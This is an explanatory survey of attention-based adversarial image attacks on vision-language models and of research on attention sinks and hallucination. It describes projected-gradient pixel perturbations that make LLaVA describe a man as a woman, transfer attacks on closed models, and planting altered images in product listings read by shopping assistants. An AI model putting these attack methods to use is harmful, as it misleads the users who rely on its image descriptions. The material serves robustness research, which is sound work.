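# Attention-based attacks on visual grounding in vision-language models

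## How a vision-language model turns an image into words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question. Its descriptions usually read smoothly even when they are wrong, and an attacker can deliberately cause errors by slightly altering the image. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using LLaVA-1.5, an openly available VLM, and a photo of a man eating breakfast. At the first step of the attack, the model described a man at a dining table with a bowl of cereal. By the eighteenth small adjustment to the pixels, it described "a woman sitting at a dining table" and holding a box of cereal. The paper's experiments set the maximum change to any pixel value at between 2 and 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale, which is hard to notice by eye. The attack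 aims to create an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the model's attention whatever the content.

### From pixels to image tokens

Most VLMs consist of a visual encoder, a small connecting network called a projector, and a language model. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) credits LLaVA with standardising this layout, which the InternVL and Qwen-VL families later adopted.

LLaVA crops the photo to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes. The encoder, a network called CLIP that was trained on pairs of images and captions, turns the patches into 576 vectors (lists of numbers). These vectors are the wrong length for the language model, so the projector converts them into image tokens, each as long as the vector that stands for a word. In the original LLaVA,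 which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector was a single learned matrix; later models mostly use a small two-layer network. The image tokens are then combined with the tokens of the question in one sequence, which is passed to the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL enter the context in the same way as the vector of any other token.

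Newer models compress more at this stage. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 cuts an 896×896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 image tokens, so each token covers 56×56 pixels. Gemma 4 averages blocks of nine patches and caps image tokens at 70 to 1,120, depending on the setting. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which 72 patches become 8 tokens. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model has no separate encoder and passes raw 48×48-pixel patches through one large matrix. Qwen3-VL merges each 2×2 block of encoder outputs into one image token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model, so the image enters the language model at several points.

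In encoder-based designs, the language model receives a summary of the image instead of its pixels. *From Pixels to Words* argues that encoders such as CLIP keep the high-level meaning of a scene and discard texture, local geometry and fine spatial detail. An attacker can corrupt what the image tokens contain, or change how much the later words draw on them. In the first case, if an altered photo pushes the vectors for a man's face towards those typical of a woman's face, the language model would write "woman" even if it made perfect use of its image tokens.

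### Writing one token at a time

The language model writes its answer token by token, where a text token is a word or a piece of one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, write the probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, … to a question q about an image x as a product:

P(answer | x, q) = P(y₁ | x, q) × P(y₂ | x, q, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, q, y₁, y₂) × …

At each step, the last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary (about 262,000 in Gemma 4), and the model converts these scores into probabilities. A decoding rule then selects the next token. Greedy search takes the most likely token, nucleus sampling draws at random from the few most likely tokens, and beam search extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the best. The model appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the process until it produces an end marker.

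Each word the model generates therefore becomes part of the input for the words after it, so one early error can affect a whole paragraph. Suppose that, for the clean photo, "man" has a probability of 0.52 and "woman" 0.46 (invented numbers). Under greedy search, moving 0.04 from "man" to "woman" changes the chosen word. The pronouns then tend to follow, as in the breakfast example, where the attacked description continues with "her" and "She".

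### Attention

Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. The language model has a stack of layers, and in each layer every token gathers information from the tokens before it and from itself. The usual formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what information would be useful at the token's position, the key describes what information the position holds, and the value is the content itself. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with each available key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), which gives a score that is high where query and key match. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, because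 long vectors tend to give large dot products, which push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Take four tokens that the model might consult just after it has written "The image features a":

| Token | Score | e^score | Attention weight | Weight if the last score were 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image token over the man's face | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
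| Image token over the cereal box | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| "describe", from the question | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| "a", from the answer so far | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Total | | 11.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weights sum to 1 because the layer divides each number by their total, so raising one token's score lowers the weights on the others. In the last column, the score of "a" rises to 3, and the weight on the man's face falls from 0.64 to 0.24 although its own score has not changed. An attacker can therefore make the model draw less on the face by raising another token's score. A token also cannot attend to nothing, because four equal scores, however low, give weights of 0.25 each.

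The final step multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. A token's contribution therefore depends on both its weight and its value, and a token with a weight of 0.64 and a value close to zero adds almost nothing. This makes an attention map, the table of weights between all pairs of tokens, an incomplete picture of what the model "looked at". According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B has 28 layers, each with 16 parallel copies of the operation, called heads, which makes 448 maps for a single answer.

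Some recent models use full softmax attention in only some of their layers. *ReLoop-UME* lists Qwen3.5-2B with six such layers and 18 layers of linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less computation. In Gemma 4, most layers let each token attend only to a window of nearby tokens. LLaVA-1.5, like most models in the attack literature, uses full softmax attention in every layer, so results from it may not carry over directly to these hybrid models.

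### Grounding, hallucination and confidence

Here, visual grounding means that a statement about an image depends on what the image shows. (Elsewhere the phrase often names the task of drawing a box around an object.) A statement can be true without being grounded. Wang and colleagues mention in *Mirage in the Eyes* that models tend to associate bananas with yellow. A model that writes "yellow" for a ripe banana is right, but if it would also have written "yellow" for a green one, the word comes from associations learned in training, not from the photo.

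The breakfast case is odd in a different way. The description depends very closely on the pixel values, since adjustments that leave the scene intact change "man" to "woman", but it no longer depends on what the pixels *show*. A grounding test that only checks whether the output changes when the input changes would miss this.

A hallucination is a statement that the image contradicts or does not support. Researchers usually sort hallucinations into objects that are not there, wrong attributes (a red car described as blue) and wrong relations between things. At the tenth step of the breakfast attack, the model made a relation error when it described the man as "holding a bowl in his hand". These categories can overlap. Wang and colleagues count "woman" as a hallucinated object, but it could also be called a wrong attribute of a person who is in the image. They also mark a cup of cereal as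 hallucinated in the first description, when the attack had barely begun, and VLMs make such errors even when no one is attacking them.

A description can be fluent and have a high output probability yet still be false, so checking its truth requires comparing it with the photo. Fluency is a matter of grammar and style, and Wang and colleagues found that it held up under attack while the errors multiplied. Output probability is the number a model assigns to a token given the image and the preceding text. After "She is holding a box of", the word "cereal" may well get a high probability from the preceding text alone, since the description has already mentioned breakfast food. The team asked GPT-4 to rate fluency and also computed perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, using GPT-2, an old text-only model. Because GPT-2 can't process the photo, it would give the sentence about the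 woman the same score if the photo showed an empty kitchen.

### Changing an image on purpose

An adversarial image is one altered on purpose, often invisibly, to change a model's output. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write it as x + δ, where x is the original image, δ is the perturbation, and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of the change, and p determines how to measure that size. Most attacks on VLMs use p = ∞, which allows every pixel to change but limits how much any single pixel value can change. With p = 0, ε instead limits the number of altered values, so a few values may change a lot.

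The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent, usually cited to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attacker first defines a loss, a number that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to its goal. To make the model output a chosen false sentence, the loss can be the negative logarithm of that sentence's probability. For an attack on attention, it can be a function of the attention weights. Every operation from the pixels to the output is differentiable, so the procedure that trains the network can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the loss would rise if each pixel value rose a little.

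If a pixel's red value is 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 keeps it between 112 and 128, and a step size of 2/255 changes it by 2 at a time. Suppose the gradient at this pixel is +0.003, so a higher red value would increase the loss. To reduce the loss, the attacker lowers the value by one step, to 118. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, so a gradient of +300 would have the same effect. The attacker then runs the altered image through the model again, computes a new gradient and takes another step. If the sign stays positive, the value is 112 after four steps. A fifth step would lower it to 110, which is outside the budget, so the projection puts it back to 112.

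One such change has almost no effect, but at every step the attack shifts all 338,688 colour values in LLaVA's 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Many implementations start from a random perturbation within the budget, as *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes. Wang and colleagues ran 30 steps per image.

Most attacks in this field are either targeted, aiming at an output the attacker has chosen, or untargeted, aiming at any output far from the correct one. The loss in *Mirage in the Eyes* uses only internal quantities of the model, with no target sentence or correct answer. Shifting those quantities leads the model to produce false content that the attacker did not choose, such as the woman in the breakfast photo.

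### Who could mount such an attack

The procedure above is a white-box attack because computing gradients requires the model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it on an open-weight model such as Gemma 4, which Google DeepMind released under a licence that lets anyone download and modify it. A closed commercial model has few plausible white-box attackers, mainly insiders and people who steal the weights. The gradient also depends on the user's question, so even an attacker with the weights often lacks something needed to compute it. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang and colleagues found that images optimised with one question often stop working when the question changes.

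In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the image on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then uses it on a different model. The attacker needs no access to the target except a way to get an image to it. They could upload the image to a chatbot, or attach it to a product listing that another user's shopping assistant will read, in which case the victim has done nothing unusual. Wang and colleagues tried their breakfast-style images on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash this way.

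A transferred image may not work on the new model. Wang and colleagues found that transfer works better when the surrogate and target have the same type of visual encoder. Developers often reuse encoders. Gemma 3 has a SigLIP encoder, and Qwen3-VL's encoder started from SigLIP-2, the successor to SigLIP. A company that builds a closed product on an open-weight model also gives attackers a surrogate very close to the target.

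Researchers have studied attacks with limited access to the target model more than attacks with full access. Jain and colleagues classified 65 papers on attacks and vulnerabilities in multimodal models. Of these, 36 assume no knowledge of the target's internals, 16 are white-box, 4 assume partial knowledge, and 9 are mixed. These counts are a rough guide to research on attacks that cause false descriptions, because they include attacks on safety training and on audio, and "no knowledge" covers attackers who query the target repeatedly.

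### Scoring hallucination

CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, is the oldest of the common measures. It reports the share of objects named in captions that are missing from the image, and the share of captions with at least one such error. It checks only the 80 object classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photos. This makes scoring easy and repeatable, but Wang and colleagues object that CHAIR ignores attributes and relations and cannot handle objects off the list. Their example shows the last problem, because COCO has a class for "person" but none for "man", "woman", "cereal" or "box". If the table and the bowl are in the photo, CHAIR finds no error in the sentence about the woman.

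POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) tests a model with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are not in the image, so a model that always answers "yes" gets only half right. The benchmark is still in use, and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of roughly 85 to 92 for its nine best combinations of encoder and language model. POPE measures whether a model recognizes objects when asked about them, so a model that correctly answers "no" to the spoon question may still mention a spoon when describing the image freely.

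For open-ended text, many researchers now use a language model as judge. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the VLM's description and human annotations of the image (boxes, descriptions of regions and extra facts). GPT-4 marked each sentence as correct, hallucinated or impossible to judge, and the scores are the shares of sentences and words that were hallucinated. Such a judge can catch the woman, as well as wrong colours and relations. But GPT-4 was given only the annotations, not the photo, and was told to watch for claims about things the annotations don't mention, so it can mark a correct remark as a hallucination if no annotator wrote that detail down. Human experts who labelled responses for comparison found slightly less hallucination than GPT-4 did, which the team attributed to incomplete annotations. Both found about the same increase in hallucination from clean to attacked images,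 so the judge is more reliable for comparing two conditions than for measuring how often a model is wrong.

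## Attention sinks and what they carry

Researchers use "attention sink" for three kinds of token. A text sink is in the prompt's text, usually at the start. An image sink is one of the image tokens. A response sink is a word or punctuation mark the model has already written in its answer.

Text sinks take the most attention. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) measured ten VLMs. In the seven that use full attention in every layer, a single text token took 49% to 77% of the attention from the question. In models with a Qwen3 or Mistral language model, this is the first token. In InternVL3-8B, whose language model is Qwen2.5, it is a newline in the system prompt (the fixed instructions at the start). Some text sinks have no fixed position. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (2026) cites studies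 that found sinks on various tokens with little meaning, and *Attention Reallocation* (2025) shows such sinks among a model's own output tokens.

An attacker who can change only the image cannot influence a text sink that comes before the image. Each token draws only on earlier tokens, so the key of such a sink is the same for every input, as Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Sink Token*. The attacker can influence image sinks directly, because the pixels determine the image tokens, and response sinks indirectly, because the words of the answer draw on the image.

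### Why models have sinks

Xiao and colleagues reported in 2023 that the first few tokens in a language model's input receive a large share of the attention, whatever those tokens are. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still assign its weight to some token. The first token can receive this weight because every later token can attend to it.

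According to Zhang and colleagues, Gu and colleagues later found that a sink's key acts as a bias that attracts queries regardless of content, while its value is close to zero. A head can therefore reduce its output to nearly zero by putting most of its attention on a sink.

Sinks can also be identified from their hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that a few entries of these vectors are enormous, and called them massive activations. An entry counts as one if its magnitude is greater than 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in that layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, the language model from which LLaVA-1.5-7B is derived, these are always entries 1415 and 2533. Earlier work on the first token traced them to the feed-forward networks of the early layers, which process each token separately. Since each layer adds to the hidden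 state instead of replacing it, a huge value written early can persist through the model.

Darcet and colleagues found something similar in visual encoders, where a few patches, mostly in uninformative background, have vectors far longer than the rest. They added registers, extra tokens that stand for no patch, to absorb the attention those patches had drawn, and this gave cleaner maps for locating objects. But *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that registers can become sinks themselves, and that sinks that look alike on a map can come from different computations.

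### Finding sinks among the image tokens

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed image sinks in the attention maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the word "banana", some attention went to patches unrelated to the banana. In another photo, the same irrelevant patches stood out for both "knife" and "cup". The hidden states of the tokens for these irrelevant patches had massive values in entries 1415 and 2533, as did the hidden state of the prompt's first token, but those of relevant image tokens did not.

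The team turned this into a test. For a hidden state x, they computed

φ(x) = max( |x[1415]|, |x[2533]| ) / RMS(x)

where RMS(x) is the root mean square of all the entries, a measure of their typical size. A token counts as a sink if φ(x) is at least 20. The entries to check depend on the language model, and in Qwen2-VL-7B they are 458 and 2570.

To test whether the sinks mattered, Kang and colleagues set the attention scores between text tokens and image sinks to minus infinity, which makes the attention weights zero. LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, barely changed. Masking the same number of random image tokens lowered the POPE results significantly. The team also found that the sinks added much less to the text tokens' vectors than other image tokens did, despite their high attention weights. They concluded that a model could use this attention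 better elsewhere in the image.

The comparison with random tokens is weaker than it looks, because the team drew a new random set at every layer, so the control hid many more distinct tokens across the whole model than the sink condition did. They acknowledge this inconsistency, and also that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The evidence on the sinks' location is also modest. On COCO photos, 93.7% of sinks were in the background, but so were 90.5% of all image tokens.

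The threshold also fails on some other models. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, applied it to Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes video and sound as well as text. In the deeper layers most tokens passed the test, including tokens showing a helicopter when the question was whether a helicopter was visible. They found that the entries Kang's test relies on tend to be large in many tokens. The stricter definition of massive activations picked out about one token per layer.

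### The direction of the text sink's key

Zhang and colleagues instead defined sinks by the attention they receive, then looked for a property that predicts that attention. They used V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photos. V* marks the object each question is about with a box, so the team could separate sinks from tokens that get a lot of attention because they show that object.

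For each image token, they averaged the attention weights from the question's tokens over all heads in a layer, then divided by the total for the image. With n image tokens, an even spread would give each a share of 1/n. A token is a sink if its share is at least 100 times that and it lies outside the box. A V* photo takes up about 3,300 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so the threshold is about 3% of the image's attention. With LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens it would be 17%, so sink counts are hard to compare between models with very different numbers of image tokens.

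For each model, the table shows the layer with the strongest sinks, excluding the first quarter of layers. The last two columns show the effect of removing the sinks with an edit explained below.

| Model | Language model | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of image attention | Accuracy before → after removal | Same answer after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
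| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% | 68% → 61% | 81% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% | 64% → 61% | 93% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 70% → 71% | 97% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% | 50% → 50% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma 4 | 4.4 | 63% | 68% → 65% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma 4 | 2.7 | 66% | 44% → 44% | 96% |
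| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma 4 | 2.6 | 81% | 39% → 36% | 78% |

Zhang and colleagues call a model sink-bearing if the share exceeds 15%, as it does in seven of the ten models. These sinks hardly depend on the question. When the team replaced the question with a generic prompt, 73% to 92% of the tokens that were sinks under either prompt were sinks under both.

The team argues that whether a VLM has image sinks depends largely on its language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a visual encoder but have different language models, and their sinks take 2% and 24% of the image's attention, respectively. This is good evidence, though the two models also differ in training. Size matters too, since the 2B models have weak sinks even with a Qwen3 language model.

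If the text sink's key attracts almost any query, an image token with a similar key should do the same. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured the angle between each image token's key k and the text sink's key t, after subtracting the mean image key m from both:

centred cosine = (k − m)·(t − m) / (‖k − m‖ ‖t − m‖)

They computed this centred cosine for each set of keys in a layer and averaged the results. A value of 1 means that the two keys differ from the mean in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. Subtracting the mean matters because all image keys may share a large common part. For example, the mean key could be (4, 0), the text sink's key (4, 3), an ordinary image key (5, 0) and an image sink's key (4, 1). The plain cosines with the text sink are then close, at 0.80 for the ordinary key and 0.92 for the image sink, while the centred cosines are 0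 and 1.

The team compared six possible detectors by their AUC, the chance that a random sink scores higher than a random other image token, which is 50% for guessing. In the seven sink-bearing models, the centred cosine never fell below 99.0%. The plain cosine fell to 94.0% in one model, and the length of the hidden state, which is related to Kang and colleagues' test, fell to 25.0%. Even with an AUC of 99%, about ten ordinary tokens can outrank a sink when an image has over a thousand tokens and only three are sinks. When the team took as many top-scoring tokens as there were sinks, only 7% of those tokens were sinks in Gemma-4-E2B, compared with at least 95% in the Qwen3-based models.

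### Removing sinks and making new ones

A detector only shows a correlation, so the team also edited the keys on 20 V* images in the four models that have sinks and use full attention: Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. At the layer with the strongest sinks, they subtracted the part of each sink's key that points along the text sink's key. In the three Qwen3-based models, the sinks' share of image attention fell to zero. Subtracting a random direction changed the share by at most two percentage points.

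In Pixtral, setting the sink's component along the text-sink direction to zero still left it with 25% of the image's attention. Pixtral's image keys generally point away from the text sink, so a key with no component in that direction stands out. Setting the component to the median of the image keys instead reduced the share to zero in Pixtral as well.

In the opposite experiment, they picked eight random image tokens and replaced their keys with the text sink's key. The tokens' share of all the attention on the image rose from almost nothing to between 91% and 97%. With random keys of the same length, the share was at most 9%, after the same adjustment for Pixtral. So the direction of the key is enough to create a sink, whatever the patch shows. However, they changed the keys inside the model, so the experiment doesn't show how far an attacker could shift them by changing pixels.

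The removal edit in the table applies to every layer. If u is the text sink's key scaled to length 1, the edit changes the key k of each image token whose centred cosine exceeds 0.5:

k → k − (k·u − median of k·u over the image) u

The edit leaves queries and values unchanged, so the token keeps its content and loses only its ability to attract attention. The edit skips any layer where more than 2% of the image tokens exceed the threshold, because the alignment is then a property of the whole image.

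In the four full-attention models with strong sinks, the freed attention went back to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points. The object in question received no more attention than before. Accuracy fell by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first token of the answer hardly changed, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) of about a thousandth of a nat. The divergence stayed at a few thousandths through written reasoning of up to 192 tokens in the two models the team checked, so the result isn't limited to one-letter answers.

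The sinks matter so little here because their value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median image token's. At the layers where they held 29% to 77% of the image's attention, they supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by length. Their value vectors also point in much the same direction as the text sink's, so the text sink can supply most of what they add. The paper's title describes sinks as "borrowed, not seen" because they hold attention that would otherwise go to the text sink, and the model gets almost nothing from them. They still make attention maps misleading, including for methods that use a map to choose where to crop.

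The edit hurts performance in some cases. It lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score by seven points on V* and by 13 to 14 points on another benchmark of fine detail. At layer 2, the median adjustment had accidentally created a new sink with nearly 1,000 times the uniform share of attention. When the team limited the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers, accuracy was 65%, compared with 66% in a repeat run of the unedited model.

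Removing the main sink itself, however, lowered accuracy. Yoo and colleagues largely eliminated the sink in Qwen2.5-Omni by setting the largest entry of its key to zero. Accuracy on DailyOmni, a set of questions about videos with sound, fell from 54.1% to 48.6%. In a second model, SALMONN2+, it fell from 51.7% to 37.8%. They argue that most tokens attend strongly to the sink, so its value, though small, is added to nearly every token as a shared bias. The rest of the network may depend on this bias. Zhang and colleagues' edit leaves the bias in place, because the attention returns to a text sink that supplies much the same one.

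### Gemma 4, where the text sink is out of reach

In most of Gemma 4's layers, tokens attend only to a window of nearby tokens. At the standard image size, the question is too far from the start of the prompt to attend to the text sink in these layers. Instead, a few image tokens receive 63% to 81% of the image's attention there. In the few layers with full attention, no image token receives a large share.

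Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, so that the whole prompt fitted in the window. The image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and the text before the image took 37–49%. The attention on the strongest image token fell to a third or less. This supports the idea of a stand-in, but using fewer tokens also makes the image coarser, and the attention spread across the early text, with little going to the text sink's own position.

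Unlike sinks in the other models, those in Gemma 4 have values of ordinary size, and they supply most of the attention output in their layers. In Gemma-4-E2B, removing their contribution left an output almost perpendicular to the original (cosine 0.02). The model therefore uses its image sinks, but this measurement doesn't show whether they carry facts about the photo or another constant. The key edit fails here too. It barely changed the sinks' attention, yet it altered the answers of Gemma-4-12B and E2B more than those of the full-attention models with strong sinks.

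### Information in sinks from the visual encoder

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about image sinks. They first looked at the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where three to five patches per image have vector norms above 100, while most are below 60. The language model gave these patches about seven times as much attention as the others. Inside the language model, their extremely large values were in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, while sinks that first appear in the language model have theirs in dimensions 1415 and 2533. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, also distinguish sinks that originate in the encoder from those that originate in the language model.

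Encoder sinks can collect information from the whole image, because every patch in the encoder can attend to every other. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the patch vectors to test what information they held. A classifier named the main object correctly in 86.5% of cases using the CLIP encoder's sinks, against 51.2% using other patches. The figures for scene brightness were 65.3% and 36.1%. The gap was smaller for counting objects (55.5% and 44.7%) and very small for which quarter of the image held the object (31.0% and 29.5%, with 25% expected by chance). The sinks thus seem to hold a coarse summary of the scene. The object test somewhat overstates their advantage, because the comparison used five random patches, which may all miss a small object.

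The team also tested the language model on 600 questions, giving it either only the encoder sinks or only the other patches. With the sinks alone, the model did well on questions about simple images as a whole. On detailed questions about complex images, it did better without the sinks.

Both papers could be right, because they may describe different tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that Kang and colleagues may have conflated the two kinds of sink. Kang's test checks only entries 1415 and 2533, so it should mainly catch sinks that form in the language model and miss those from the encoder. That would explain why masking the sinks it caught had so little effect. Most of Zhang and colleagues' sinks also seem to form in the language model. In the Qwen3-based models, they appear about halfway through the layers, by which time an encoder sink could already have passed its summary to the text.

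Where a sink forms can't fully explain how much it contributes to the output. Gemma-4-12B has no separate visual encoder, so its image sinks must form in the language model, yet they contribute heavily. A sink's contribution seems to depend on its value vector, which can vary between models regardless of where the sink formed.

The choice of questions may matter just as much. The questions in V* are about small details, and Luo and colleagues found encoder sinks useless or harmful for such questions. Even if Zhang and colleagues had removed a sink that held a good summary of the scene, accuracy on V* might not have changed. A better test would be to locate encoder sinks by the length of their vectors, apply the key edit to them, and then ask the model about the scene as a whole. The two papers have no model in common, so comparing their results can't settle the question.

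### The same direction affects ordinary tokens

In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues showed that the direction of the text sink's key also influences how image and question tokens compete for attention. They first confirmed that a sink draws attention because of its key. In four VLMs, they blocked attention to the original sink and copied either its key or its value to another token in the prompt. Copying the key substantially raised that token's share of attention, while copying the value made almost no difference. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, copying the key raised the share from about 0.02% to 3.0% in one measurement and 5.1% in another.

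They then turned to ordinary image and question tokens, whose keys usually have some component along the sink's direction u, either positive or negative. Multiplying this component by a factor α changes the token's attention score by

Δ = (α − 1) × c × (k·u) × (q·u)

where q is the query and c is the usual scaling factor. Suppose that c × (q·u) is 1 and α is 2. A token with k·u = 0.5 gains 0.5 on its score, which multiplies its e^score by 1.65. A token with k·u = −0.5 loses 0.5, which multiplies it by 0.61. For queries that point away from u, the effects are reversed, but most queries at the end of the prompt point towards it.

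The measurements agreed with the formula. In all four models, strengthening positive components raised attention to a token on average, and strengthening negative ones lowered it. The effect persisted through later layers. Changes of equal size in random directions had much less effect. Moving a token along this direction can therefore raise or lower the attention it receives without making it a sink. Zhang and colleagues' data also suggest a gradual transition. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about three tokens per image had keys closely aligned with the text sink's but received only 10 to 100 times the uniform share of attention.

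Zhu and colleagues used the finding to build SHRINK, which weakens the component in all keys at once while the model writes its answer. SHRINK also shifts attention between patches and words, whereas lowering only the sink's score would leave the ratios between the other tokens' weights unchanged. Averaged over nine benchmarks, accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 2.7 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 0.8 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.5 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scoring counted unfinished and ambiguous answers as wrong, so some of the gain may come from models giving complete, clear answers more often rather than using the image better.

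## Whether sinks cause false descriptions

Several research groups blame response sinks for hallucinations. On their account, a token such as a full stop gathers information from the image and the text so far, and later words attend to this token instead of the image tokens. A single vector can't hold everything in 576 image tokens, so the later words are based on an incomplete summary of the image. The model then supplies missing details by adding things that usually appear with the objects it has already named.

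If sinks cause false descriptions, errors should follow sinks, and words after a sink should depend less on the image than they otherwise would. Blocking the sink should also prevent some of the errors. Most of the evidence concerns only the order of events, so it could also be that long captions get worse towards the end for other reasons and sinks happen to appear there too.

### Columns in the attention map

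The idea goes back to *OPERA* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which studied mainly four early VLMs, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. In an attention map of a caption, each row is a word the model is writing and each column is a token it can attend to, so a token that all later words attend to appears as a vertical stripe. *OPERA* found such stripes on full stops and quotation marks, and hallucinations often began within ten tokens of a stripe.

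To measure a stripe, they took a window of recent tokens from the answer and, for each one, multiplied the attention weights it received from the tokens after it. Suppose three later tokens each give a full stop a weight of 0.3, and give a noun weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Both receive 0.9 in total, but the full stop scores 0.027 and the noun 0.012, so the product favours steady attention over a single spike. The window excludes the image and the prompt, so the score detects only response sinks.

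Huang and colleagues hypothesised that these tokens serve as summaries. They cited earlier work on language models, which found that a few "anchor" tokens collect information in the shallow layers and that the deep layers use these tokens to predict the next word. In a VLM the image tokens usually come first, so visual information may weaken as it passes from one summary to the next. Their example is a model that mentions cars because the previous sentence mentioned a road.

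One test split captions of 5,000 COCO photos at the summary tokens and computed CHAIR, a measure of hallucinated objects, for each piece. Later pieces had more hallucinations, but this could be due to their position in the caption rather than to the summary tokens.

The ten-token figure also needs a baseline. If every sentence is 20 tokens long and its full stop is a sink, half of all words fall within ten tokens after a sink, whether they are true or false. *SAGE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on COCO and HalluBench, with errors frequently following within five tokens of a sink. That window is narrower, but we still need to compare how often errors and correct object words fall inside it.

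The order of events also leaves the cause uncertain. A full stop counts as a sink because later words attend to it, and Huang and colleagues noticed that the stripe becomes visible only several words after its token. The hallucination may already be in the text by then. The model may have attended less to the image for some other reason, and the stripe may be a symptom of that.

### Training captions that drift from the image

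Wang and colleagues, who attacked the breakfast photo, traced the problem to training data. Developers use example answers to teach VLMs to follow instructions, and other models wrote many of these answers. GPT-4 wrote those in LLaVA-Instruct-150k from captions and object boxes, without access to the photos. The team found that such answers tend to describe the scene first and then add material less closely tied to it. An answer about a classroom ends by calling it a modern learning environment, and one about zebras in a zoo goes on to discuss the educational role of zoos. In ALLaVA-4V, a second dataset, a description of a vintage car even includes the wording on a banner behind it.

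They measured this drift with CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a sentence. In both datasets the score fell markedly after the first few sentences. It declined similarly in captions that InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 wrote for photos from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed annotations, under greedy search, beam search and nucleus sampling. The team also located the sink in each caption and found that the mean score was clearly lower after it than before it.

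Wang and colleagues concluded that models learn from their training data to answer in two parts, and that the sink marks the boundary between them. MiniGPT-4 shows the same pattern, although they describe its training data as closed. They think this suggests the problem is widespread, but the pattern could also have a cause unrelated to the training captions. Retraining one model on captions cut off after the first few sentences would be a fairer test.

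A low CLIPScore doesn't necessarily indicate an error, either. The words on the banner were presumably correct, but a sentence about them describes little of the scene and may well score low. The two-part pattern in the training data is mainly evidence that answers become less central to the image.

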